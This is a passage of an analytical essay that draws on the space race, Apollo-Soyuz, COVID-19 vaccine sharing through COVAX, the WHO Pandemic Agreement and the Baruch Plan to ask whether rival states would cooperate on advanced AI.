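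Americans were less enthusiastic at the time than the later celebrations suggest. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, compared polls from the 1960s and found that more than half the public thought Apollo was worth the money only around the time of the landing in July 1969. On 18 September 1963, Kennedy told NASA's administrator, James Webb, that he didn't think the space programme had "much political positives", according to the National Coalition for History.

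### The offer to go together

Two days after that conversation, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, Kennedy proposed a joint US-Soviet expedition to the Moon and asked why the first flight there should be "a matter of national competition" (quoted in the JFK Library's description of the speech). Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported that the Soviet delegates seemed delighted and that Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko called the speech "very good".

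Kennedy had already raised the idea with Khrushchev in private. In his letter congratulating Khrushchev on Gagarin's flight, which appears in the National Security Archive's *US-Soviet Cooperation in Outer Space, Part 1* (2021), he said he hoped the two countries could work together in space. He suggested a joint effort again at their only meeting, in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after committing the United States to the landing, but Khrushchev was not interested. As The Space Review notes, the public learned of the Vienna suggestion only after the UN speech.

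The offer is hard to reconcile with the rest of Kennedy's record. Only two months earlier, he had defended the Moon flight as proof of "the capacity to dominate space", according to *The Partnership* (1978), Edward and Linda Ezell's history of Soviet-American cooperation in space. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, studied Kennedy's motives in January 1964 and doubted that budget pressure or the deadline was the main one. Cross follows Frye in thinking that Kennedy wanted better relations with the Soviet Union. Relations had improved since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries came close to nuclear war, and their governments had just agreed to stop most nuclear tests.

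But Frye did not have the tape of 18 September, which the Kennedy Library released in 2011. The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) places the conversation at perhaps the lowest point of Kennedy's enthusiasm for the landing. Kennedy asks Webb whether the landing will come only after his second term. A joint flight could have eased that problem as well as the Cold War, so cost and politics probably mattered more than Frye could tell. Some officials saw a further advantage, and Cross quotes one who reasoned that if the Soviets refused an offer and the Americans then won, "we would gain doubly".

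Kennedy followed the speech with an order on 12 November 1963. In National Security Action Memorandum 271, he told Webb to develop proposals for cooperation with the Soviet Union, including on lunar landings, and to report on progress by 15 December. The text survives in the CIA's *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters (NSAM No. 271)* (1963). The memorandum was confidential, so Kennedy is very unlikely to have written it for show. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had already suggested that the Americans carry out the landing, the most prestigious part of the expedition, while the Soviets provided unmanned flights and logistical support.

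Accounts of the Soviet response differ. NASA describes Khrushchev as unenthusiastic, whereas Cross writes that he accepted the idea in principle. An American intelligence memo that she quotes may explain the difference. Its author thought Khrushchev regarded the offer as vague and could reply "in vaguely approving terms" without committing himself to negotiations. In 1962 Khrushchev had also made cooperation on space exploration depend on progress towards disarmament, which would have required a much larger agreement.

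The offer met resistance in Washington too. The House voted to prohibit funding for joint ventures with the Russians, and Congress then barred NASA from spending its 1964 budget on a joint landing with any country without congressional consent. Kennedy was assassinated ten days after he signed the memorandum. Johnson repeated the offer as president, but NASA's planners proposed only unmanned flights. They warned that space technology was partly interchangeable with military technology, and they wanted to see whether the Soviets would keep their existing agreements. Johnson endorsed this cautious approach in *Cooperation with the USSR on Outer Space Matters* (1964).

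Historians still disagree about whether the United States and the Soviet Union could have gone to the Moon together. Khrushchev's son Sergei, an engineer in the Soviet missile industry, said in the 1990s that his father had at first refused because he feared the Americans would discover how weak Soviet missile forces were. Sergei recalled that his father was coming round to the idea by November 1963, but did not trust Johnson as he had begun to trust Kennedy. John Logsdon, a historian of Kennedy's space policy, believes that Kennedy meant his offer of a joint mission seriously but leaves open what would have followed.

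Sergei Khrushchev's account depends on his memory of conversations more than thirty years earlier. Even if it is accurate, a joint landing would have required his father to open secret rocket programmes to the Americans and Kennedy to win over a Congress that had just voted against him. It seems possible but unlikely. The Apollo programme that flew fails the first test, because the Soviet Union took no part, and the third, because rivalry was the reason for it. The other two tests don't really apply, since the rivals had no arrangement in which either could give something up.

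### What the rivals agreed while racing

The governments did make smaller agreements during the race. On 7 March 1962 Kennedy sent Khrushchev a list of possible joint projects, and Khrushchev replied favourably on 20 March, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Dryden and the Soviet academician Anatoli Blagonravov then worked out the details. By June they had agreed to share weather data and coordinate weather satellites, map the Earth's magnetic field, and conduct communications experiments with the American satellite Echo. The agreement survived the Cuban missile crisis that autumn, and the two governments reported it to the UN in December.

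Cross makes the best case that a sense of common purpose lay behind US-Soviet cooperation in space. Rocket enthusiasts in many countries had argued since the 1920s that space should be a peaceful field for all humanity. Their idea gained official support during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, when scientists from 67 countries studied the Earth and shared their data. The Soviet Union supplied 15 of the 48 ships for the Year's ocean research and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, during the Year. Cross thinks this shared ideal explains why the two powers chose to cooperate in space, a field full of military technology, during the worst years of the Cold War.

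The ideal probably did make it easier for scientists to work together, and they did most of the practical negotiating. Political leaders had further reasons to cooperate. The State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129* records that McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, urged NASA to "go a little out of their way to find good projects" because the United States would benefit from appearing cooperative. He also thought progress might calm the dispute over Berlin, a goal closer to a common interest. Cross admits that the effort to cooperate was often stronger than the cooperation itself. Neither side had to give up much, since each could share weather data and magnetic measurements without showing the other its rockets.

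The Outer Space Treaty was a more lasting achievement. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened it for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before the landing. Its members promise not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon, not to claim any part of space as national territory, and to use the Moon only for peaceful purposes. Kennedy had prepared the way for the weapons ban in his UN speech by accepting a Soviet proposal to negotiate one.

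Both governments gave up little by making these promises. Missiles on the ground or in submarines were cheaper than bombs in orbit, easier to control and usually more accurate. The treaty still allowed those missiles, although they pass through space on their way to a target, and it allowed spy satellites. Neither side knew in 1967 who would reach the Moon first, so the ban on territorial claims protected each in case it came second, and both could keep racing.

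The treaty therefore passes the first test easily but the second only weakly, as the Soviet Union showed by developing a missile that would enter orbit and bring its warhead down before completing a full circuit of the Earth. The American government decided that testing it did not break the treaty, partly because the missile never completed an orbit. The treaty does better than Apollo on the third test, because both powers had a real interest in keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit and the Moon out of a territorial dispute. The rule has lasted for nearly sixty years, and no country is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit since it took effect.

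The treaty has come under some strain. In 2024 American officials accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, which Russia denied. Scott quotes Scott Pace, who ran the US National Space Council in Trump's first term, denying that space is a "global commons". Pace was disputing the idealistic reading of the treaty rather than its bans, and a government can keep those bans without accepting that space belongs to humanity. The treaty is good evidence for the limitation version of the claim, at least where the forbidden weapon offers little advantage. An AI treaty that banned only systems neither government wanted might last just as well, but a state that expected to win by building superintelligence would give up far more by promising not to build it.

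### Apollo-Soyuz

American and Soviet crews did not meet in orbit until July 1975, after the United States had won the race to the Moon and stopped going there. An Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz, and the crews visited each other and tested a docking system that might allow one country to rescue the other's astronauts.

The National Security Council's *International Space Cooperation* (1970) records that President Richard Nixon decided, a year after the first landing, to seek space cooperation with Moscow. He and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the agreement in May 1972, during détente, the period when the superpowers tried to reduce tension. According to The Space Review, the joint flight was in many ways meant to be détente's most visible symbol.

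Rivals did take part, and they accepted some risk. Critics in the United States called the project a technological giveaway. But the risk was small, because nobody could learn to build an Apollo spacecraft by visiting a factory, and no more than about 300 people from the two countries ever dealt with each other directly. The common interest in rescue was real, but politics had more influence on when the flight took place.

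Plans for another joint mission after Apollo-Soyuz came to nothing as US-Soviet relations worsened, and space cooperation shrank sharply after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. It revived when relations improved, and eventually led to the International Space Station. Apollo-Soyuz may well have helped by giving engineers on both sides practice in working together. But cooperation in space usually followed the state of political relations, so it would be risky to expect a joint AI project to keep two hostile governments cooperating.

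### What other countries received

A defender of Apollo as a human achievement can accept all this and still say the motive hardly matters. The United States may have gone to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union, but people everywhere watched the landing and learned from it. Michael Collins, who orbited the Moon while Armstrong and Aldrin landed, remembered that on the crew's world tour people kept saying "we did it", meaning humanity. Armstrong and Aldrin also left messages from 73 heads of state on the Moon, along with medals that had belonged to two Soviet cosmonauts.

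Other countries took part in NASA's work and benefited from it. Australian antennas picked up the first pictures of the moonwalk. Swiss scientists provided an experiment to collect solar wind particles, and Armstrong and Aldrin set it up before they planted the American flag. NASA later sent Moon rocks to laboratories around the world. Cross counts about 55 countries in NASA's wider cooperative programmes during the 1960s. The agency launched their scientific instruments and trained their researchers, and European engineers took home what they learned about rockets and satellites. Each country paid for its own contribution, and everyone had to publish the results.

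This is a respectable record for the by-product version of the claim, although the Moon landing deserves only part of the credit. Satellites for weather forecasting, communications and navigation have been far more useful to most countries than anything astronauts brought back. Johnson recommended such satellites in his memo of April 1961, partly because they could serve other nations. Kennedy told Webb that they could wait, among other projects, and so put the race ahead of the work that would most clearly benefit the rest of the world.

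The United States also had reason to share the landing, because it had gone to the Moon for prestige and a secret landing would have won it none. It was less willing to share when doing so might create a competitor. In the early 1970s, France and West Germany needed American rockets to launch their Symphonie communications satellites, and the United States agreed only on condition that they did not use the satellites commercially. This helped persuade European governments to build their own rocket, Ariane.

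Advanced AI looks more like those satellites than like the landing. Scott observes that the effects of the space race were largely confined to aerospace and telecommunications, while people expect AI to affect every part of the economy. Countries that never reached the Moon lost little. If a lead in AI brings wealth and military power, the leading country will have strong reasons to withhold its best technology.

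## Did the COVID-19 vaccine effort put common need before national interest?

COVID-19 vaccines were a harder test of governments' willingness to share than the Moon landing. Every country needed them, few could make them, and for most of 2021 there were not enough. Even so, people often remember the effort as a success of cooperation. *Challenges in Equitable COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution* (Bae, Gandhi and colleagues, 2020) attributes the rapid progress partly to "historically unparalleled international support and cooperation".

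That description fits the development of the vaccines better than their distribution. As with Barrett's asteroid, one country could develop a vaccine alone, but sharing scarce doses meant some people at home had to wait longer.

### From genome to vaccine

Vaccine designers needed the virus's genome before they could start. On 11 January 2020 Edward Holmes, a virologist in Sydney, posted it online on behalf of Zhang Yongzhen, whose laboratory in Shanghai had finished sequencing it on 5 January. Zhang did not have his government's permission, and the next day the authorities ordered his laboratory to close for "rectification". The Associated Press later reported that Chinese government laboratories had also sequenced the genome and that officials had held back the results for more than a week.

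Perhaps the most useful act of sharing in the pandemic came from scientists who bypassed a government to release the virus's genetic code. With the code, a company could design a vaccine without a sample of the virus. Moderna, an American company, and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a design two days after the release and injected their first volunteer on 16 March.

Vaccine developers could work so fast because other people had spent decades on the underlying science. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines give the body's cells temporary instructions for making a piece of the virus, which the immune system learns to recognise. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman of the University of Pennsylvania showed how to alter mRNA so that it did not provoke a harmful inflammatory reaction. Other researchers learned to wrap it in tiny particles of fat. A group working on MERS, an earlier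 coronavirus, found a way to hold the virus's spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Companies patented much of this work, but scientists anywhere could read the results because researchers routinely published them, without any treaty between governments.

The first mRNA vaccine to reach the public came from a partnership between the German company BioNTech and the American company Pfizer. BioNTech had the design, and Pfizer could run very large trials and manufacture at scale. The German government awarded BioNTech up to €375 million. The two firms cooperated across a border, but they came from allied countries and expected to share the profits.

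BioNTech also signed an agreement with Fosun, a Chinese company, to develop and sell the vaccine in China. People in Hong Kong and Macau received it, but Beijing never approved it for general use on the mainland and relied there on Chinese vaccines that gave weaker protection. Although the companies cooperated across the main political divide, the Chinese government declined most of the benefit.

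### Operation Warp Speed and its rivals

A company normally develops a vaccine in stages. It tests safety in a few dozen people, then the dose in hundreds, then efficacy in tens of thousands. It pays for large-scale production only after those trials. Most candidates fail, so waiting for each result before paying for the next step saves money, but the whole process usually takes years.

Operation Warp Speed, which the Trump administration announced in May 2020, moved the financial risk from the companies to the government. Officials chose six candidates using three technologies, so that one scientific failure would not stop them all. They paid for large trials and let the stages overlap. Moderna began its trial of 30,000 people in July, little more than four months after it first injected a volunteer. The government also paid factories to produce doses that it would have to throw away if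 the trials failed, and promised to buy vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked. Pfizer took no development money from the programme, but it had a $1.95 billion contract for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

Paying for vaccine candidates that were likely to fail made sense. If each candidate has a 30% chance of success and the chances are independent, a government that backs one has a 70% chance of ending up with nothing. If it backs six, that falls to about 12%. The real chances were not independent, since all the candidates targeted the same protein, but backing several still reduced the risk of ending up with none. A few billion dollars of wasted production was also a small loss compared with another month of the pandemic.

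The programme's budget grew from about $10 billion at the start to about $18 billion by the end of 2020. American regulators authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December, eleven months after Holmes posted the genome, and Moderna's a week later. The programme fell far short of its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021, but no one had ever developed a vaccine against a new disease so quickly.

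China and Russia ran their own programmes. The Chinese companies Sinopharm and Sinovac used an older method, based on killed virus, and tested their vaccines in countries such as Brazil and Turkey because China had too few infections. Russia registered a vaccine in August 2020, before any large trial, and named it Sputnik V after the satellite. In July 2020 the American, British and Canadian governments accused Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research, and American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with probing the computer networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. Russia and China denied involvement.

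The rivals did not work together to make COVID-19 vaccines, although American and Soviet scientists had once worked together against smallpox. The rivals had no arrangement that a crisis could have broken. Chinese scientists gave up an advantage by releasing the virus's genome, which the Chinese state had wanted to withhold. Each government wanted to protect its own people and reopen its own economy, and a vaccine did both whether or not foreigners benefited.

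None of this diminishes the achievement, which is the best support in recent history for the by-product version of the claim. Having separate programmes even helped, because they tried different methods and added to the world's vaccine supply. How much the rest of the world benefited depended on who got the vaccines and when.

### COVAX and the scramble for doses

The World Health Organization (WHO) set up COVAX, the arrangement for sharing vaccines among countries, in 2020 with the vaccine-funding alliance Gavi and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations. Its founders wanted countries to buy vaccines together. Richer countries would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those of 92 poorer ones. COVAX would spread its orders over many candidates, as Warp Speed did, so that even a small country would have a share in whichever vaccine worked. It would then send doses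 to every country in proportion to population until each had enough for 20% of its people, which would cover health workers and most older people.

Joining COVAX made sense for countries that could not afford to order six unproven vaccines by themselves, but it was less attractive to those that could. COVAX let its richer members also sign their own contracts with manufacturers, probably because they would not have joined otherwise, and most treated the common pool as a reserve. By mid-November 2020, high-income countries, with 14% of the world's people, had reserved just over half of the doses in orders announced by governments, according to a count by Anthony So and Joshua Woo in the *BMJ*. This is vaccine nationalism, in which governments secure doses for their own people ahead of others who need them more urgently.

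COVAX aimed to provide at least two billion doses in 2021, but *How enlightened self-interest guided global vaccine sharing benefits all* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it had delivered less than half of that by the beginning of 2022. Rich governments were only partly responsible for the shortage. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) also attributes it to companies that did not meet their obligations to COVAX and to deliveries that arrived unpredictably, sometimes with doses close to expiry. Many people also refused vaccines. But COVAX raised its money later than rich countries did, which put it further back in the queue for doses. *COVID-19 Vaccines*, a study of how the first doses were distributed, suggests that COVAX could have prevented much of the hoarding by investing earlier in research and development.

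Governments then restricted exports. The United States never formally banned them, but it used contracts and emergency powers to put American orders first, and hardly any American-made doses left the country in the first months of 2021. At the end of January, the European Union began requiring manufacturers to get permission before exporting doses. Italy used the rule in March to block a shipment of 250,000 doses to Australia, although the EU as a whole kept exporting in large quantities.

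India's export restrictions did COVAX the most damage. The Serum Institute of India was supposed to provide much of COVAX's early supply. In March 2021, as a severe wave of infections began, India stopped most vaccine exports, and it did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. Few people would call the decision greedy, since India was a poorer country whose hospitals were running out of oxygen. COVAX could do nothing about the restrictions because its contracts were with manufacturers, and it had no power over the governments of the countries where they made the vaccines.

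COVAX was still the main source of vaccines for the poorest countries. By the end of June 2022, WHO's African region had received 625 million doses, about two-thirds of them through COVAX, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines*. The total was 40% of what the region needed to vaccinate 70% of its people.

### Vaccines in the contest for influence

China, Russia and India all sent vaccines abroad while the United States and most of Europe were still vaccinating at home. China sold most of the doses it exported and donated the rest. The United States began donating on a large scale in the summer of 2021, when President Joe Biden promised poorer countries 500 million Pfizer doses. He promised another 500 million in September. It is hard to know how much of this generosity came from rivalry. American officials worried about Chinese and Russian influence, but a donor's motives did not change how well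 its vaccines protected people.

Rivalry also gave governments a reason to discredit each other's vaccines. In June 2024 Reuters reported that the US military had run a secret social media campaign in the Philippines from spring 2020 to mid-2021. The military used fake accounts, including at least 300 on Twitter, to pose as Filipinos and attack the quality of Chinese masks, test kits and eventually the Sinovac vaccine, the first available in the country. It extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where it used fake accounts to tell Muslims that Chinese vaccines might contain pork gelatine. The Pentagon defended its use of social media as a way to counter hostile influence and pointed out that China had spread false claims blaming the United States for the virus.

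Nobody has measured how many people refused a vaccine because of the campaign. Filipinos already distrusted vaccines after a 2017 scandal over a dengue vaccine, and doses were scarce. But the campaign is stronger evidence about motives than any hoarding, because a government that hoards doses is protecting its own people. To limit China's influence, the United States discouraged people in an allied country from taking the vaccine they could get. This is a particularly clear example of the concern for relative gains that Grieco described.

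### How many lives the vaccines saved

Watson and colleagues produced the best-known estimate of how many deaths vaccination prevented. They adjusted a model of how the disease spreads until it reproduced the deaths in each of 185 countries and territories, which gave them the rate of transmission over time. They then ran the model with the same transmission but no vaccines, and calculated how many more people would have died from 8 December 2020 to 8 December 2021.

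Using officially reported COVID-19 deaths, Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths that year. Because many countries register deaths poorly, they also made an estimate from excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in a normal year. This second estimate was 19.8 million, or 63% of the 31.4 million people who would have died without vaccines. About four-fifths of those saved were protected by their own vaccination, and the rest by lower infection rates around them and less pressure on hospitals.

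The table gives the results by national income. The last two columns show how many more deaths vaccines would have prevented if every country had reached COVAX's 20% target, which applied only to poorer countries, or WHO's later 40% target.

| Countries | Fully vaccinated by 8 December 2021 | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented at 20% | Further deaths prevented at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
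| High-income | 68.8% | 66 | – | 20 |
| Upper-middle-income | 50.1% | 37 | – | 51,110 |
| Lower-middle-income | 29.8% | 22 | 75,540 | 347,500 |
| Low-income | 3.6% | 2.7 | 81,750 | 200,000 |

A person in a rich country gained about 24 times as much protection from death as a person in one of the poorest. Yet meeting COVAX's target of vaccinating 20% of each country's population would have saved only about 157,000 more people, less than 1% of the total saved by vaccines. This is partly because the target was low, which *COVID-19 Vaccines* calls ineffective for stopping the spread of the virus, and partly because poor countries have young populations. In low-income countries, meeting the target would still have increased the number of lives saved by 45%, a figure often misread as 45% of all deaths there.

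These figures do not measure how many people died because rich countries hoarded vaccines. The model adds doses without taking any from rich countries. A fair test would move doses from rich countries to poorer ones and count deaths in both.

Watson and colleagues' estimate of 19.8 million lives saved assumes that people and governments would have behaved the same way without vaccines, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Many countries ended restrictions because their people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, they would probably have kept some of those restrictions, and fewer people would have died than in the model. Some of the benefit counted as lives saved was therefore the freedom to reopen. The study also leaves out China, and its estimates of excess deaths in many countries come from another model. WHO and Gavi, which helped to run COVAX, were among its funders but had no part in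 the analysis. Despite these limitations, the vaccines clearly saved millions of lives.

### When sharing doses helps the donor

During the pandemic, officials often argued that nobody was safe until everyone was safe. If that were literally true, even a selfish government would have shared its vaccines. Two groups have since tried to work out when a selfish government would share.

Han and colleagues modelled the world as seven regions connected by air travel, four of which produce vaccines. Each producing region vaccinates its own people up to some level, then gives a percentage of its new doses to a common pool, which distributes them by population, as COVAX did. The researchers compared each combination of level and percentage with a "selfish" policy of sharing only once everyone at home had been vaccinated.

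Giving away every dose from the beginning was best for the world, reducing infections by about 11%, but it increased them by about 4% in Europe and Central Asia, one of the donor regions. Both the producing regions and the others could benefit if producers vaccinated about 60% of their own people before donating, and both were likely to benefit if producers waited until about 80%. With the best timing, the producing regions had 16.7 million fewer infections and 82,000 fewer deaths than under the selfish policy, and the other regions had 4.3 million fewer infections and 7,000 fewer deaths. The donors benefited because the drop in infected travellers prevented more infections than the longer wait for doses caused at home.

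*Pursuing equitable access to vaccines for the next epidemic* (Chou, Ko and Chao, 2024) uses a simpler model of two countries, with figures based on the United States. One country starts vaccinating on day 300, and the other has no vaccine until the first one shares. The pandemic counts as over in a country once infections fall below one person in a thousand and stay there. The country without vaccines does best if sharing starts at once. The donor shortens its own pandemic if it shares at the right time, which may not be immediately. But in this model vaccinated people can never catch the disease. In reality, protection against infection faded, and the Omicron variant, which appeared in November 2021, infected huge numbers of vaccinated people.

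It would be easy to conclude that governments simply failed to see their own interest. I think the models support a less flattering view of the interest itself. — 

In Han and colleagues' model, a self-interested producer should keep its doses until about 60% of its people are vaccinated. High-income countries as a group had fully vaccinated 69% of their people by December 2021, so they probably passed 60% only that autumn, when COVAX's deadline was close. COVAX had asked them to share from the start, but under the model, a selfish government had little reason to do so for most of 2021.

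The model also applies the same policy to every producing region, which leaves out a collective action problem. Suppose that each of ten countries loses 3 units of benefit if it shares its doses, but its sharing gives every country, including itself, 1 unit. If all ten share, each gains 10 units and loses 3. But a country's own sharing returns only 1 of the 3 units it loses, so each country does better by keeping its doses whatever the others do, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

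The producing regions are also not the same as the rich countries, although Han and colleagues sometimes write as if they were. South Asia is a producing region, so some of the 82,000 lives saved on the donors' side may have been in India or Pakistan.

Politics also made sharing harder. Chou and colleagues observe that it is hard to persuade people to give vaccines away while the disease is out of control in their own country. Voters could see relatives waiting for an injection, but not the variants that sharing doses might have prevented abroad. Both studies came out after the emergency, and in early 2021 no minister knew how long protection would last or how dangerous the next variant would be. Omicron arrived just as rich countries had doses to spare, and many of them used those doses for boosters.

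### The case for putting one's own people first

Defenders of national priority say a government has special duties to the people who elect it and pay its taxes. American taxpayers bore the risk of Warp Speed, and they might not have agreed to if the first doses had gone elsewhere. Without that money, there would have been fewer vaccines for anyone. Chou and colleagues, who want more sharing, concede that it may be unfair to ask people in rich countries to give up vaccines while their own outbreaks are uncontrolled.

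Watson and colleagues found that vaccines prevented about 46 deaths for every 10,000 doses in high-income countries and 26 in low-income ones. Rich countries had older populations and more effective vaccines, so sending doses abroad would not always have saved more lives. But these figures are averages. The first dose for a nursing-home resident was far more likely to save a life than the last one for a healthy student, and the argument for sharing concerns the later doses.

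Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed a similar limit in *On the Ethics of Vaccine Nationalism* (2021). A government could keep vaccines until deaths at home fell to about the level of a bad flu season, and should then share them. This seems a reasonable compromise, and it answers the claim that any preference for one's own citizens is wrong. It does not justify the decision many governments made in 2021 to vaccinate low-risk people at home while nurses in other countries had no vaccines.

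### The Pandemic Agreement

Governments tried to agree on better rules for the next pandemic. WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. In its central bargain, countries quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences, and in return receive part of what companies make from them. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would aim to give WHO access to 20% of its vaccines, tests and treatments as it produced them. The manufacturer would donate at least 10% of its production and sell WHO the rest of the 20% at affordable prices. WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need.

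This would fix a weakness of COVAX, since WHO would have a claim on production before rich countries placed their orders. Governments' promises about their own conduct are weaker. Under the text WHO published, each country "shall consider" setting aside part of its purchases for others and "should avoid" stockpiles that unnecessarily exceed its needs. Emergency trade restrictions should be proportionate and temporary. A government could probably repeat most of what it did in 2021 without breaking these rules. A somewhat firmer clause in WHO (2025) requires governments to develop policies on attaching access conditions, such as licences for manufacturers in developing countries, to the research they fund.

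Technology transfer was the last point in dispute. Governing Pandemics Snapshot (2025) describes a final session of more than 24 hours in which some countries insisted that transfer be strictly voluntary while others wanted stronger obligations. The Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement* attributes the discretionary wording to high-income countries protecting their industries.

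The negotiators left the details of the central bargain to an annex, which they have still not finished. They missed their May 2026 deadline and asked for another year (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026). According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries object that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence and owed something for it. In October, Ramakrishnan (2026) reported for the advocacy group Third World Network, in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, that delegates were still discussing which pathogens the system should cover.

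Negotiators reported significant progress but had no agreed text when their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) says that three more rounds will follow before the new deadline of May 2027. Countries cannot sign the agreement until they adopt the annex, and it needs 60 ratifications to take effect, according to MyJoyOnline. There is still no binding rule on what a country should get in return for sharing a pathogen's genome, nearly seven years after Zhang released the one for COVID-19.

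The United States will not be part of it for now. President Trump ordered a withdrawal from WHO on his first day back in office, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. HHS's *Fact Sheet US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* puts recent American payments at about $111 million a year in dues and $570 million in voluntary contributions. In *Termination of US Membership in the World Health Organization*, Rubio and Kennedy accused WHO of obstructing the sharing of information that could have saved American lives. They prefer to work with other countries directly. Their complaint has some basis, because China did delay releasing information while WHO publicly praised it. But WHO had no power to compel China to share information, and losing its largest funder will not give it that power.

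Vaccine sharing had mixed results on the four tests. Rivals took part. China joined COVAX in October 2020, and the United States, which had refused under Trump, joined under Biden. Neither gave up much, because both served their own people first and mostly shared what they could spare. A common interest in ending the pandemic was one motive, alongside compassion and a wish for influence. COVAX kept going under strain but fell badly behind. It had delivered almost two billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but it reached that total two years late, when many of the people it was meant to protect had already been infected.

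Al Ramiah and colleagues cite this precedent in support of a worldwide AI pause, which would require the leading countries to stop building something they want. COVAX did not ask governments to stop making vaccines or buying them for themselves, yet the richest governments still would not wait their turn for doses.

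## Why did common control of nuclear technology fail, and what replaced it?

In 1946 the United States offered to give up the atomic bomb, which no other country had, if the rest of the world accepted international control of nuclear technology. The offer failed within months. Had it succeeded, common interests would have displaced national rivalry, with rivals managing their most powerful weapon together instead of competing over it. Instead, the United States and the Soviet Union later agreed on narrower rules, while each kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other.

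### The American plan

The first detailed plan for common control came from a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. Its consultants included David Lilienthal, a public administrator, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. In their March 1946 report, they argued that inspection alone would not work. If inspectors found a plant that separated uranium, its owners could say they were making fuel for power stations, and the inspectors would have to prove otherwise.

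The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, that would own every uranium mine and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still operate research reactors and power stations under licence. Nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so if inspectors found one outside the Authority's control, they would know that its owner was cheating. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, none would start far ahead of the others in making bombs.

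*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode for people who work on AI governance, points out some gaps in the plan. Its designers hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists immediately doubted this would work, and they were right. The plan also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, and whether it would destroy its existing ones or pass them to the UN. The United States would hand over its mines, plants and knowledge in stages, and give up its bombs at the end.

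President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas and changed the plan. The original report relied on transparency and cooperation, as Los Alamos National Laboratory notes, but Baruch's speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators. Permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their veto to escape it. Baruch also left more of the mining to private companies and wanted an early survey of the world's uranium. The United States would stop making bombs only once the whole system of control was working.

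### The Soviet answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs, so it would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

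Each plan thus required the other side to give something up first. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with: American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress. Baruch, he argued, was "asking her to reveal her only two cards immediately", after which the Americans would decide whether to keep playing.

The Soviet position shifted slightly. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, after one of his scientific advisers warned that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose all verification (checks that each party is keeping an agreement). The Americans held to the core of their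 plan. They never considered concessions on the Authority or on the order of the stages, according to a history of the talks by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office.

On 31 December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, so its abstention in effect ended the plan. The Commission kept meeting for some time, and the UN dissolved it in 1952.

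### Why the plan failed

Some critics blamed Baruch's changes, above all his attack on the veto. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty and started building bombs, the others could respond however they chose, including by war, whatever the Security Council decided. Baruch therefore spent much of the negotiation on a point of little practical value, and he had made so much of it in public that he could hardly retreat. But the Acheson-Lilienthal report also had the United States give up its bombs last, so restoring the report's wording would not have removed the main Soviet objection.

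The order of steps was a harder problem. Only the United States had bombs, so any sequence would leave one side exposed for a time. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the Americans could learn where its mines and laboratories were and then abandon the agreement. If the Americans disarmed first, they would have to trust Stalin not to finish a bomb in secret.

The Americans would have been unwise to trust Stalin. He had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his weapons either. Holloway thinks Stalin took the talks seriously mainly as a way to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly.

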